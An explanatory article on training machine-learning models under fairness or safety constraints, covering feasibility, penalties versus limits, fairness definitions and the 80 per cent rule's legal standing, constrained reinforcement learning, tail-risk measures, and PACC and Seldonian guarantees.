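# Defining and checking feasibility when machine-learning models are trained under safety or fairness constraints

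## What does it mean to train a model under a constraint?

Constrained learning means training a machine-learning model to do its task as well as possible while keeping some measured quantity of its behaviour within a stated limit, called a constraint. The quantity may be the difference between two groups' approval rates, the average harm score of a chatbot's replies, or a medical test's false-alarm rate. A model is feasible if it satisfies all its constraints and infeasible otherwise, regardless of its accuracy.

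The idea predates machine learning. In the 1930s the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out which decision rule catches the most true cases when its false-alarm rate may not exceed a fixed limit, and their result is still central to textbooks such as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). They assumed the relevant probabilities were known, but a developer who trains a model has only data, which causes much of the subject's difficulty.

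### Parameters, losses and two kinds of average

Suppose a lender must approve or refuse loan applicants from two groups, A and B. It has records of past applicants, each labeled creditworthy or not, and wants a classifier, a program that takes in an application and returns a decision. The lender must also keep the two groups' approval rates within 0.05 (five percentage points) of each other.

The classifier's decisions depend on adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. A simple scoring formula may have a dozen of them and a large neural network billions. Training is the search for values of θ that make the decisions good, and "good" needs a number, so the developer chooses a loss: a score for each decision, low when the decision matches the label. If a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one 0, the average loss is the error rate. (Training usually works on a smooth substitute,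 because it moves the parameters in small steps and an error rate changes in jumps.)

The records that the developer uses for this search are the training set. They are a finite sample, and the lender cares about something larger, the whole population of people who might apply. Every average therefore comes in two versions. The empirical value is the average over a particular sample, which anyone holding the sample can compute. The population value is the average over the entire distribution that the sample came from, and the developer can only estimate it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* connects the two with an equation that is trivially true:

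population loss = training loss + (population loss − training loss).

The bracketed term is the generalisation gap. Training can reduce the first term and still leave this gap large, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training records. The same equation holds for any constrained quantity, such as the lender's approval gap, and the bracketed term is then the constraint generalisation gap.

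The lender estimates population values from held-out data, which are records it uses neither to fit θ nor to choose among candidate models. Because the model does not depend on these records, an average over them does not systematically make the model look better than it is, but it still has sampling error. With 400 held-out applicants from each group and approval rates near one half, the measured difference between the rates has a standard deviation of about 0.035, which is not small compared with a limit of 0.05.

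### The constrained problem

In its usual form the problem reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; Z)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[g(\theta; Z)] \le c.$$

Here Z is a random draw from the population, ℓ is the loss, g is the constrained quantity, c is the limit, and 𝔼 is the population average. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) allows any number of constraints, each with its own limit and distribution, so a requirement can apply to one subgroup or to deliberately corrupted inputs.

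The lender's rule can be written in this form. Suppose 80 per cent of applicants belong to A and the rest to B. Let g be 1/0.8 = 1.25 for every approval in A, −1/0.2 = −5 for every approval in B, and zero for every refusal. The average of g over all applicants is then A's approval rate minus B's. One constraint requires that average to be at most 0.05, and a second requires the same of −g. Small groups cause trouble because one approval in B moves the average four times as far as one approval in A.

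The feasible set is the set of all θ that meet every constraint, and the solution is the member of that set with the lowest loss. The set may be empty, in which case *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) assigns the problem the value infinity. The lender's feasible set is not empty, because a classifier that approves everybody has an approval gap of zero. That classifier is useless despite being feasible, so training must still minimise the loss. If the lender also required an error rate below 5 per cent, the set might well be empty.

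A limit on the parameters themselves, such as a cap on how many may be nonzero, can be checked exactly by counting, but the lender's constraint cannot be evaluated because, as Chamon and colleagues stress, it is an average over an unknown distribution. The developer can instead impose a sample version, which replaces population averages with averages over the training set. This creates two feasible sets, one on the training data and one on the population, and a classifier close to the edge of the first may lie outside the second.

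A lender can't assume that an accurate classifier will be even-handed. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) show why with a small hiring problem in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. Applicants come in equal numbers from two groups. Their true aptitudes average 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and each résumé score x is the aptitude plus random noise. The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is 2x/3. Its average is 2/3 for group A, which is 1/3 too low, and −2/3 for group B, which is 1/3 too high, so the groups' average errors differ by 2/3. This disparity comes from the loss itself, since the groups are equally represented, the labels are correct, and the formula never uses group membership. Neither a better fit nor infinite data would remove it.

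### A limit and a price

The common alternative to a constraint is a penalty. The developer picks a weight λ, adds λ times the constrained quantity to the loss, and minimises the total. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes penalties as the default way to enforce constraints in deep learning. They are appealing because the total is a single number that ordinary training software can minimise. But λ only sets how much extra error the developer will accept for a given reduction in the constrained quantity. It does not specify that quantity's final value.

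Suppose the lender can choose among three classifiers.

| Classifier | Error rate | Approval gap | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.160 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.170 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

With a limit of 0.05, classifier 2 is the right choice because it is feasible and makes fewer errors than classifier 3. But no value of λ gives it the lowest total, since its total is below classifier 1's only when λ is above 0.625 and below classifier 3's only when λ is below 0.5. At λ = 0.5, classifier 1 has the lowest total, 0.160, although its gap is more than twice the limit. The total also doesn't show whether a classifier is feasible. A fourth classifier with an error rate of 0.14 and a gap of 0.04 would have the same total at λ = 0.5 and would be feasible. Chamon and Ribeiro make a related theoretical point, that the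 classical guarantees that training results carry over to new data apply to the total but not to the requirement within it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that the same thing can happen when the choices form a continuum. They minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x being at most some limit. For a limit of 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. If a developer instead minimises cos x plus a fixed weight times sin x, with no constraint, any weight below 1 puts the minimum at x = π/2, where sin x is 1. Any weight above 1 puts it at x = 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is at its maximum. No weight puts the minimum between these two points. If the problem is convex, meaning that the loss and the constraint are bowl-shaped functions of the parameters, then under standard conditions some weight makes the constrained solution a minimiser of the total too.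 The developer would still have to find that weight, and training a neural network is not a convex problem.

This matters more in practice when a tolerable weight is hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent, and tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54 per cent or less, and the six largest gave averages of 75 per cent or more. They then let the weight change during training, raising it while the constraint was violated and lowering it when the constraint was more than satisfied, with the same 20 numbers as step sizes. Fifteen of these runs reached the 70 per cent target, with an accuracy of 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the feasible fixed-weight model closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might well have found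 a good fixed weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

Thomas and colleagues found similar sensitivity to the weight in the hiring problem. Bringing the average disparity below 0.1 took a weight between 4 and 5 (they give both 4.0 and about 4.9). Half that weight left the disparity well over the limit, and double it met the limit but reduced accuracy more than necessary. In *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026), where a network had to classify handwritten digits and also reconstruct them, a tenfold change in a fixed weight drastically altered the trained model. Weights are even harder to set when there are several requirements, because they interact. By contrast, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) observe in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that a limit such as 80 per cent recall in India (the share of true cases there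 that the classifier must catch) means the same whether it stands alone or beside a hundred others.

Some of this criticism depends on the kind of penalty. If the lender penalizes only the part of the gap above 0.05, classifiers 2 and 3 incur no penalty, classifier 1 is penalized for an excess of 0.07, and any weight above about 0.71 selects classifier 2. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods of this type from their objection. Even then, a penalty of zero shows only that the constraint holds at the points where the penalty was computed. In one experiment in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, a network had to fit a curve that never reversed direction, with the slope checked on a fixed grid. The penalty fell to zero, but the curve still reversed direction between grid points.

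A penalty describes the developer's aim more accurately than a constraint when no particular threshold matters and the developer merely prefers less of something. A model trained with a penalty can also be feasible, because feasibility depends on the finished model and not on the training method. For example, a penalised classifier with a population gap of 0.03 meets the lender's limit of 0.05. The advantage of a constraint is that it puts this limit on record, so an auditor can check the model against it and any later decision to relax it is visible. Stating a constraint does not guarantee that training will satisfy it. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed the available algorithms and found none with convergence guarantees for the general case of neural networks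 under constraints estimated from samples.

### Where a limit can fail

Between the lender's intention and the treatment of actual applicants there are five places where the limit can fail.

1. The requirement is written badly. A classifier could approve the creditworthy applicants in A and an equal share of B picked at random, and the approval gap would be zero. If the lender meant that creditworthy people should have the same chance in both groups, the formula has missed it.
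2. Training does not reach the limit. The search ends with a gap of 0.08 on the training records themselves.
3. The training value differs from the population value. The gap is 0.05 on the training records and 0.07 among applicants at large. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, regard slight violations of this kind as the thing to expect.
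4. The held-out test misleads. A classifier with a population gap of 0.08 will show a gap under 0.05 in about one in five samples of 400 applicants per group. A test that demands a safety allowance for sampling error (a confidence bound) makes such luck rarer, while repeated testing on the same records makes it more common.
5. The population in use differs from the one tested. The lender opens branches in another region, different people apply, and a gap that really was 0.04 becomes 0.09.

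Success on one point does not make up for failure on another. For example, a million held-out records would almost completely settle the fourth point but would not help settle the first.

The questions follow the order of the list, which is roughly the order in which a developer runs into these problems. The first questions are how to write the requirement, what counts as meeting it, why training falls short, and whether a limit met on the training data holds, or can be made to hold, on new data. The later questions cover testing on held-out data, first for classifiers and then for language models, changes in the population after release, and finally what one can conclude from a finding of feasibility.

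## How is a fairness or safety requirement written as a constraint?

"Treat both groups fairly" and "don't give harmful answers" are too vague to test. To turn either into a constraint, a developer must decide what to measure, which people or situations to include, the maximum allowed value, and whether that limit applies to the average or to each case. Whether a model is feasible can depend on these decisions.

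The choice of population is easy to overlook. Suppose the lender has two branches of equal size, each with the same mix of groups. One branch approves 60 per cent of applicants in group A and 40 per cent in group B, and the other does the reverse. Both groups then have an overall approval rate of 50 per cent, so the gap is zero across the business but 0.20 at each branch. If the lender wants to limit the gap at each branch, it needs a separate constraint for each, and it will have half as much data to check each one.

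### Two definitions of fairness

Write f = 1 if the classifier approves an applicant and f = 0 if it refuses. Let G be the applicant's group, and let Y = 1 if the applicant is creditworthy. The lender's existing rule is a version of demographic parity (equal approval rates) with a tolerance of 0.05:

$$\left|\,P(f=1 \mid G=A) - P(f=1 \mid G=B)\,\right| \le 0.05.$$

Equal opportunity compares only the creditworthy applicants. It means that the groups have equal true positive rates, the true positive rate being the share of creditworthy people whom the classifier approves:

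$$\left|\,P(f=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) - P(f=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)\,\right| \le 0.05.$$

This example has 1,000 applicants, 800 from A and 200 from B, treated as the whole population so that there is no sampling error. The creditworthy applicants number 480 in A (60 per cent) and 80 in B (40 per cent).

| | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants approved in A (of 480) | 384 | 384 |
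| Other applicants approved in A (of 320) | 16 | 16 |
| Creditworthy applicants approved in B (of 80) | 52 | 64 |
| Other applicants approved in B (of 120) | 44 | 6 |
| Approval rates in A and B | 50%, 48% | 50%, 35% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| True positive rates in A and B | 80%, 65% | 80%, 80% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.15 | 0 |

Classifier X satisfies demographic parity but fails equal opportunity, because a creditworthy person has a 65 per cent chance of approval in B and an 80 per cent chance in A. Classifier Y does the reverse, and its approval gap comes from the difference between 60 and 40 per cent in the records. If that difference reflects who can repay, the lender has a reason to prefer equal opportunity. If it reflects biased record-keeping or past exclusion from credit, equal opportunity preserves the bias, because it is computed from the recorded labels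 without correcting them.

The lender could impose both constraints. A classifier that treats A as before and approves 64 creditworthy and 26 other applicants in B has an approval gap of 0.05 and no equal opportunity gap. Its error rate is 15.4 per cent, compared with 13.4 per cent for classifier Y. Some other pairs of fairness definitions cannot both be satisfied except in special cases, which is one reason training can end without a feasible model.

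A third common constraint, the 80 per cent rule, limits a ratio instead of a difference. When A has the higher approval rate, it reads

$$\frac{P(f=1 \mid G=B)}{P(f=1 \mid G=A)} \ge 0.8.$$

Classifier X has a ratio of 0.96 and passes, while classifier Y has a ratio of 0.70 and fails. The ratio test can be looser or stricter than the lender's 0.05 limit on the gap, depending on the approval rates. Rates of 60 and 50 per cent pass the ratio test (0.83) but fail the gap test (0.10), while rates of 10 and 6 per cent fail the ratio test (0.60) but pass the gap test (0.04). The ratio test is harder to satisfy for a lender that approves few people.

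### From rates to averages

An approval rate doesn't quite fit the form 𝔼[g] ≤ c from the previous section, because it is a ratio of two averages. B's approval rate is the share of all applicants who belong to B and win approval, divided by the share who belong to B:

$$P(f=1 \mid G=B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,f \cdot \mathbf{1}\{G=B\}\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,\mathbf{1}\{G=B\}\,]},$$

where **1**{G = B} equals 1 for members of B and 0 for everyone else. Only the numerator depends on the classifier, since no choice of parameters changes how many applicants belong to B. The lender can therefore fix the denominator at 0.2, and the rate becomes an ordinary average in which each approval in B counts 1/0.2 = 5. This is where the weights of 1.25 and −5 in the lender's constraint came from.

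For equal opportunity, the denominators are the shares of all applicants who are creditworthy members of group A (0.48) and group B (0.08). An approved creditworthy applicant then has a weight of about 2.08 in A and 12.5 in B, and only 8 per cent of the records can be used to measure B's true positive rate. If the lender has to estimate these shares from a sample, the estimates add some error.

The 80 per cent rule takes one more step, because both of its rates depend on the classifier. Multiplying through by A's approval rate turns it into

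0.8 × (A's approval rate) − (B's approval rate) ≤ 0.

An approval in A now counts 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, an approval in B counts −5, and the average must not exceed zero. Classifier Y has 400 approvals in A and 70 in B, which give (400 − 350)/1,000 = 0.05, so it breaks the constraint. Classifier X gives (400 − 480)/1,000 = −0.08 and satisfies it. Under the rewritten constraint, a classifier that refuses everybody scores exactly zero and is feasible, although its ratio of approval rates is 0/0, which is undefined.

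Some requirements can't be written as an average of one score per applicant. Precision is the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy, so its denominator depends on the classifier. The lender can still write a requirement that precision be at least 0.9 this way, by multiplying both sides by the denominator. But for a requirement that two groups' precisions differ by at most 0.05, multiplying out the denominators gives products of averages instead of a single average.

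The resulting constraints are linear in the decisions f (Cotter and colleagues call them "linear combinations of indicators") but not in the parameters θ. Training relies on smooth substitutes for f, called surrogates, which cause further problems.

Requirements unrelated to fairness fit the same form. Examples in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) include limiting the fraction of customers a company's model selects for an offer. A company may also want to cap churn, the fraction of cases on which a new model and its predecessor disagree, because frequent changes disorient users and disrupt other software. The paper sets every limit to zero without losing generality, since limiting g to c is the same as limiting g − c to zero.

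### The 80 per cent rule in law

The four-fifths rule comes from US employment regulation. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, enforcement agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest rate for any group (EEOC, 1978). The Guidelines cover employment, so a lender that uses the figure does so by analogy.

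Xue and colleagues restate the rule for classifiers as a requirement that the favourable prediction rate in minority groups be at least 80 per cent of the majority's. This simplifies the Guidelines, which use the same threshold but compare each group with whichever group has the highest rate. That group may change as a model trains. One way to cover every possibility is to write a constraint for each ordered pair of groups, which would mean 20 constraints for the five racial and ethnic categories in the Guidelines.

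The Guidelines also allow for judgement, which a fixed constraint does not. Suppose an employer selects 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another. The ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more applicant from the second group would raise it to 0.8, and the Guidelines allow agencies to disregard differences that rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

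A ratio below 0.8 does not establish that a selection procedure is illegal. Under the Guidelines, an employer can justify a procedure with adverse impact by validating it, that is, by producing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. The agencies also look first at the whole selection process. Suppose a screening model passes 50 of 100 applicants from A and 35 of 100 from B, and interviewers then hire 10 of those from A and 9 of those from B. The model's ratio is 0.70, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.90, so the agencies usually would not pursue the model separately. A developer who constrains only the model therefore imposes a different requirement from the one in the Guidelines.

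In May 2023 the EEOC issued *Title VII and AI*, a technical document on how existing law may apply to selection tools that use AI. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination in employment. It covers disparate impact, meaning harm to one group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The 80 per cent rule is an agency rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact.

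The rule's standing weakened in 2026. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines were unconstitutional. It objected that they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. It acknowledged that the Guidelines were still in effect. The federal government's personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, a change that took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

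The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. On the agenda's timetable, the 80 per cent rule would remain in force through the end of 2026.

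Rescission would not remove liability for disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991 without an 80 per cent threshold. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims, and that a growing number of jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools.

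The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On that view, an employer that trains a hiring model to satisfy the 80 per cent rule may be breaking the law. By contrast, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that disparate-impact law is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable when automated systems reject qualified people. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), employers are unsure whether to keep testing for disparate impact at all.

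### Safety as a limit on total cost

Unlike a lending model, a robot takes a sequence of actions, each of which affects what happens next. Reinforcement learning trains such systems by letting them act and rewarding good results. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process. At each step t, the system is in a state s_t, chooses an action a_t, and receives a reward r. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The rule that chooses actions is the policy, which has parameters θ.

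A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number at each step, a cost k, which might be 1 for a near-collision and 0 otherwise. Training seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost per episode (one complete run, such as a delivery) stays within the limit:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} k(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le c.$$

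This resembles the lender's problem, except that the population depends on θ. In the basic lending setting, applicants come from the same distribution whatever the classifier decides. A robot's policy affects the situations it encounters, so changing θ changes which situations are averaged over, and costs recorded under an old policy may poorly predict those under a new one.

The limit applies to the average over episodes, so the best feasible policy may exceed it in some of them. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a crowded hall, earning a reward of 10 with two near-collisions, or go around it, earning 4 with none. The limit is an average of one near-collision per delivery. Always going around is feasible and earns 4. Choosing the route by a coin toss is also feasible and earns 7 on average, the most any feasible policy can earn, but half of the deliveries then have two near-collisions,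 twice the limit.

Many versions also discount later steps by multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. Discounting simplifies the mathematics, but a limit on discounted cost can still allow high costs late in a long episode.

### Averages, tails, probabilities and single cases

A chatbot can be treated as a one-step version of the same problem, with the user's prompt as the state and the response as the action. The cost often comes from a learned cost model that scores how harmful a response is. Suppose negative scores mean harmless, positive scores mean harmful, and the constraint is a mean cost of at most 0.

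If 99 of 100 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the mean cost is (−99 + 50)/100 = −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. The constraint would still hold if the harmful response had a cost of +99, because the negative costs of the harmless responses offset it. A chatbot could therefore lower its mean cost by being slightly more polite in ordinary conversations. If the developer counts every negative cost as zero, the mean becomes 0.5, and a limit of zero permits no harmful responses.

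Other forms of constraint treat these 100 responses differently.

| Requirement | Value for the 100 responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 0 | −0.49 | met |
| Probability of a positive cost at most 5% | 1% | met |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% at most 0 | 9.2 | broken |
| Every response's cost at most 0 | 50 (the highest) | broken |

The mean of the worst 5 per cent is an example of conditional value at risk, a measure that came into machine learning from finance. The five worst responses here have costs of 50, −1, −1, −1 and −1, which average 9.2. For a cost X and a worst fraction α, the general formula is

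$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{u}\ \Big\{\, u + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-u,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

With α = 0.05 and u = −1, the formula gives −1 + (0.01 × 51)/0.05 = 9.2, as it should. The formula is useful because the quantity inside the braces is again an ordinary average, with one extra number, u, to adjust during training. The developer must choose α, and the choice can determine whether the constraint holds. With α = 0.6, the average cost over the worst 60 per cent of responses is (50 − 59)/60 = −0.15, and the constraint holds again.

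A probability limit has the form P(bad event) ≤ p. The probability is also an average, taken over a score that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. It ignores severity, so the 100 responses would have the same 1 per cent rate whether the worst cost were 0.1 or 5,000. A probability limit therefore suits events that are about equally bad whenever they occur, such as a robot leaving its permitted area. If a cost is never negative, a limit on its average also limits the probability of a high cost, because the probability of a cost of at least a is at most the mean divided by a (Markov's inequality). The chatbot's scores can be negative, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

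When a constraint limits the rate of harm, the unit used to measure it, such as a step or a response, matters as much as the percentage. A robot with a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident at each step, independently of other steps, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident in 1,000 steps. A chatbot that gives a harmful response once in 10,000 responses does so about 100 times a day if it answers a million prompts daily.

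The strictest form requires g(θ; x) ≤ c for every input x. A robot's speed limit may take this form, and so may a rule that a higher income never lowers a credit score. Testing a finite set of cases cannot by itself prove that such a constraint holds, because a violation may lie between them, as with the curve in the previous section that reversed direction between grid points. The developer must either prove that the constraint holds or build it into the system, for example with a controller that caps speed commands at the maximum.

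Fairness can also be a case-by-case constraint. The lender might require that changing only the group listed on an application never changes the decision. A classifier that never uses the group satisfies this constraint. It can still violate demographic parity, much as the hiring formula in the previous section produced unequal errors without using group membership.

### Who chooses the number, and why it isn't zero

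Sometimes a regulator sets the limit, as with the 80 per cent rule. That figure began as a guide to when agencies would regard a disparity as evidence, and the Guidelines do not present it as the point where unfairness begins. A budget may limit how many customers can receive an offer. For a robot, a developer might use the accident rate of the system it replaces, so that the new one is no worse. Zero on a cost model's scale separates harmless from harmful only as accurately as the model's builders placed it.

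Perfect equality is rarely workable as a fairness constraint. In a sample of 401 applicants from A and 200 from B, for example, a classifier that gives each applicant a definite yes or no can equalise the two approval rates only by approving everybody or refusing everybody, because 401 is a prime number. Even if the rates were exactly equal in the population, no finite sample could show that the gap was zero rather than 0.0001. Developers therefore replace equality with a tolerance, such as the lender's 0.05.

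The choice of tolerance has consequences for people. If 10,000 members of B apply in a year, a gap of five percentage points can mean 500 fewer approvals than they would have had at A's rate. A smaller tolerance reduces that number but takes more data to verify. With the 400 held-out applicants per group in the earlier example, a tolerance of 0.01 would be far smaller than the sampling error.

### The metric and the goal

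Critics of this approach object that a model can satisfy a metric without treating people fairly or safely. For example, Classifier X satisfies demographic parity by approving 44 applicants in B who are not creditworthy while refusing 28 who are. Those 44 may take on debts they cannot repay. Equal opportunity avoids this failure but depends on the label, and a lender usually learns whether someone repays only if it granted the loan. Safety metrics have similar gaps. A robot that never moves has no collisions, and a chatbot can produce text that a cost model scores as harmless but a person would consider harmful.

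Adding constraints can close particular gaps, but each constraint covers only what its formula measures. The classifier that met both of the lender's constraints approved 22 per cent of the applicants in B who were not creditworthy and 5 per cent of those in A, a difference that neither constraint measures.

Defenders of explicit limits can grant all this and reply that every system involves some such choice, and that people can inspect and dispute a written one. An applicant's lawyer can argue that the lender should have compared creditworthy applicants, measured each branch separately, or set the limit at 0.02. People have been able to argue over the 80 per cent rule partly because the agencies published the number and the groups it applied to. This is a good reason to write limits down, but it doesn't ensure that a particular limit is the right one. Outsiders also need the lender to disclose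 the limit. If the lender announces only that its model passed a fairness check, nobody outside can tell whether it is using classifier X or classifier Y.

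## When does a trained model count as meeting its constraints?

Suppose the lender's trained classifier has an approval gap of 0.049 on the training records. Whether it meets the limit of 0.05 depends on whether the limit applies to those records or to the population, whether a small excess is acceptable, and whether the training procedure is allowed to fail occasionally.

### Feasibility on the sample

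The weakest standard is empirical feasibility, which requires only that the empirical value be within the limit. The lender's classifier meets this standard regardless of its population gap.

Requiring empirical feasibility can also exclude the right model. Chamon and colleagues give an example with two constraints and two candidate models, both feasible on the population. The better model, with a loss of 1/16, lies exactly on both limits. In a sample, random variation puts it slightly over one limit or the other, because the same random average enters the two constraints with opposite signs. Training under the sample constraints therefore picks the worse model, with a loss of 1/8, no matter how many records there are. Loosening the sample limits slightly would readmit the better model, but in other problems it could also admit models that the population limits exclude. When requirements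 are strict, there may be no feasible model on the sample even though one exists on the population.

### A small excess, most of the time

Chamon and Ribeiro define a standard for the population, called probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learning. It extends a basic notion of learning theory, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which concerns only the loss. Let V(θ) be the population value of the constrained quantity (here the approval gap), L(θ) the population loss, and L* the lowest loss of any feasible model. The trained model θ̂ must satisfy

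$$\Pr\big(V(\hat\theta)\le c+\varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ L(\hat\theta)\le L^{*}+\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The tolerance ε is the most by which the model may exceed the constraint limit or the best feasible loss. The failure probability δ is the largest accepted chance that the model exceeds either by more than ε. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the lender needs at least a 95 per cent chance of getting a classifier whose population gap is at most 0.06 and whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best feasible one. A classifier with a gap of 0.058 could therefore count as a success, even though it exceeds the limit of 0.05. The lender can estimate the gap from held-out data, but it can't check the loss requirement as directly because it doesn't know L*.

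A set of candidate models is PACC learnable if some procedure can achieve this for every positive ε and δ, given enough data. Chamon and Ribeiro's original theorem stated that minimising the training loss under the sample constraints would achieve this, with a number of records that grows as 1/ε² but only as the logarithm of 1/δ. In the two-model example, however, the loss stays at 1/8 instead of approaching 1/16, and Chamon and colleagues conclude that such training does not meet the PACC standard in general. They also define a weaker standard, near-PACC learning, which allows an additional fixed error in the loss, but not in the constraints, that more data will not remove.

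The number of records needed can also depend on the population. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) allow for this explicitly in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*. They argue that earlier guarantees do so implicitly, because they assume that some model meets the constraints with room to spare, and the amount of room depends on the population. The lender therefore can't look up how many records it needs. For the very flexible models they study, they also find that a fixed excess over the limit can remain in the guarantee however much data there is, although it vanishes in well-behaved problems.

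For constraints on individual cases, Chamon and Ribeiro use ε differently. They allow such a constraint to fail on a set of cases with total probability up to ε, and they put no bound on how badly it fails there. Suppose the constraint is that an applicant's listed group must never change the decision. With ε = 0.01, it may fail for one applicant in 100. If all of those applicants belong to group B, which makes up a fifth of the total, it fails for 5 per cent of that group.

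One of Chamon and Ribeiro's experiments illustrates approximate satisfaction. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Reversing the recorded gender changed about 8 per cent of its predictions on the test data. When they trained it with a constraint on every case, the network was insensitive to gender on over 99 per cent of the test data, though still not in every case.

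### No tolerance above the limit

Thomas and colleagues do not allow any excess. Their requirement applies to the algorithm a, meaning the whole procedure that takes a data set D and returns a model a(D):

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

Here g(θ) is a single number for the whole model, the population value minus the limit, so for the lender g(θ) = V(θ) − 0.05. Algorithms that satisfy this criterion are called Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The criterion limits how often violations happen but not how large they are, so returning a classifier with a population gap of 0.051 is a failure, as is returning one with a gap of 0.5.

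Some authors use ε for the limit itself, which can cause confusion. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian criterion to the demographic parity gap and requires the gap to be at most ε. Its model recodes personal data for others to use, and the limit must hold for every classifier built on the recoded data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the criterion to language models, assuming that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in training.

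A PACC guarantee holds only when there is enough data, but a Seldonian algorithm must meet its criterion with any amount. With 20 records, the lender has little basis for confidence in any useful classifier. Thomas and colleagues therefore let the algorithm return "No Solution Found", which counts as meeting the criterion. This works if the lender can keep its existing system, but not if it needs a new model. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is also Seldonian, so the criterion needs to be paired with a measure of usefulness.

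A developer can turn a PACC guarantee into one without a tolerance by training to a tighter limit. If the lender trains to 0.04 with ε = 0.01, then with probability at least 95 per cent the population gap is at most 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. However, the guarantee then compares the model's loss with that of the best model under the tighter limit. Suppose the lender can choose only between a classifier with a gap of 0.04 and an error rate of 0.15, and one with a gap of zero and an error rate of 0.17. With ε = 0.02 it would have to train to 0.03, and the benchmark error rate would rise from 0.15 to 0.17. With ε = 0.06 the conversion would fail, because the lender would have to train to −0.01 and an absolute gap cannot be negative.

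Tightening c doesn't work the same way for case-by-case constraints, because there ε is a share of cases rather than an amount of excess. The lender could instead write the permitted share into the constraint, for example by requiring that group membership affect at most 1 per cent of decisions, and then apply the Seldonian criterion to that share.

### What δ refers to

A finished classifier is either feasible or infeasible, depending on whether its population gap is at most 0.05. The 95 per cent probability applies to the procedure, because the classifier it returns depends on randomly drawn data. If 1,000 lenders each drew their own records from the same population and followed the same Seldonian procedure with δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 of them would end up with an infeasible classifier. All the applicants to those lenders would face a gap above the limit.

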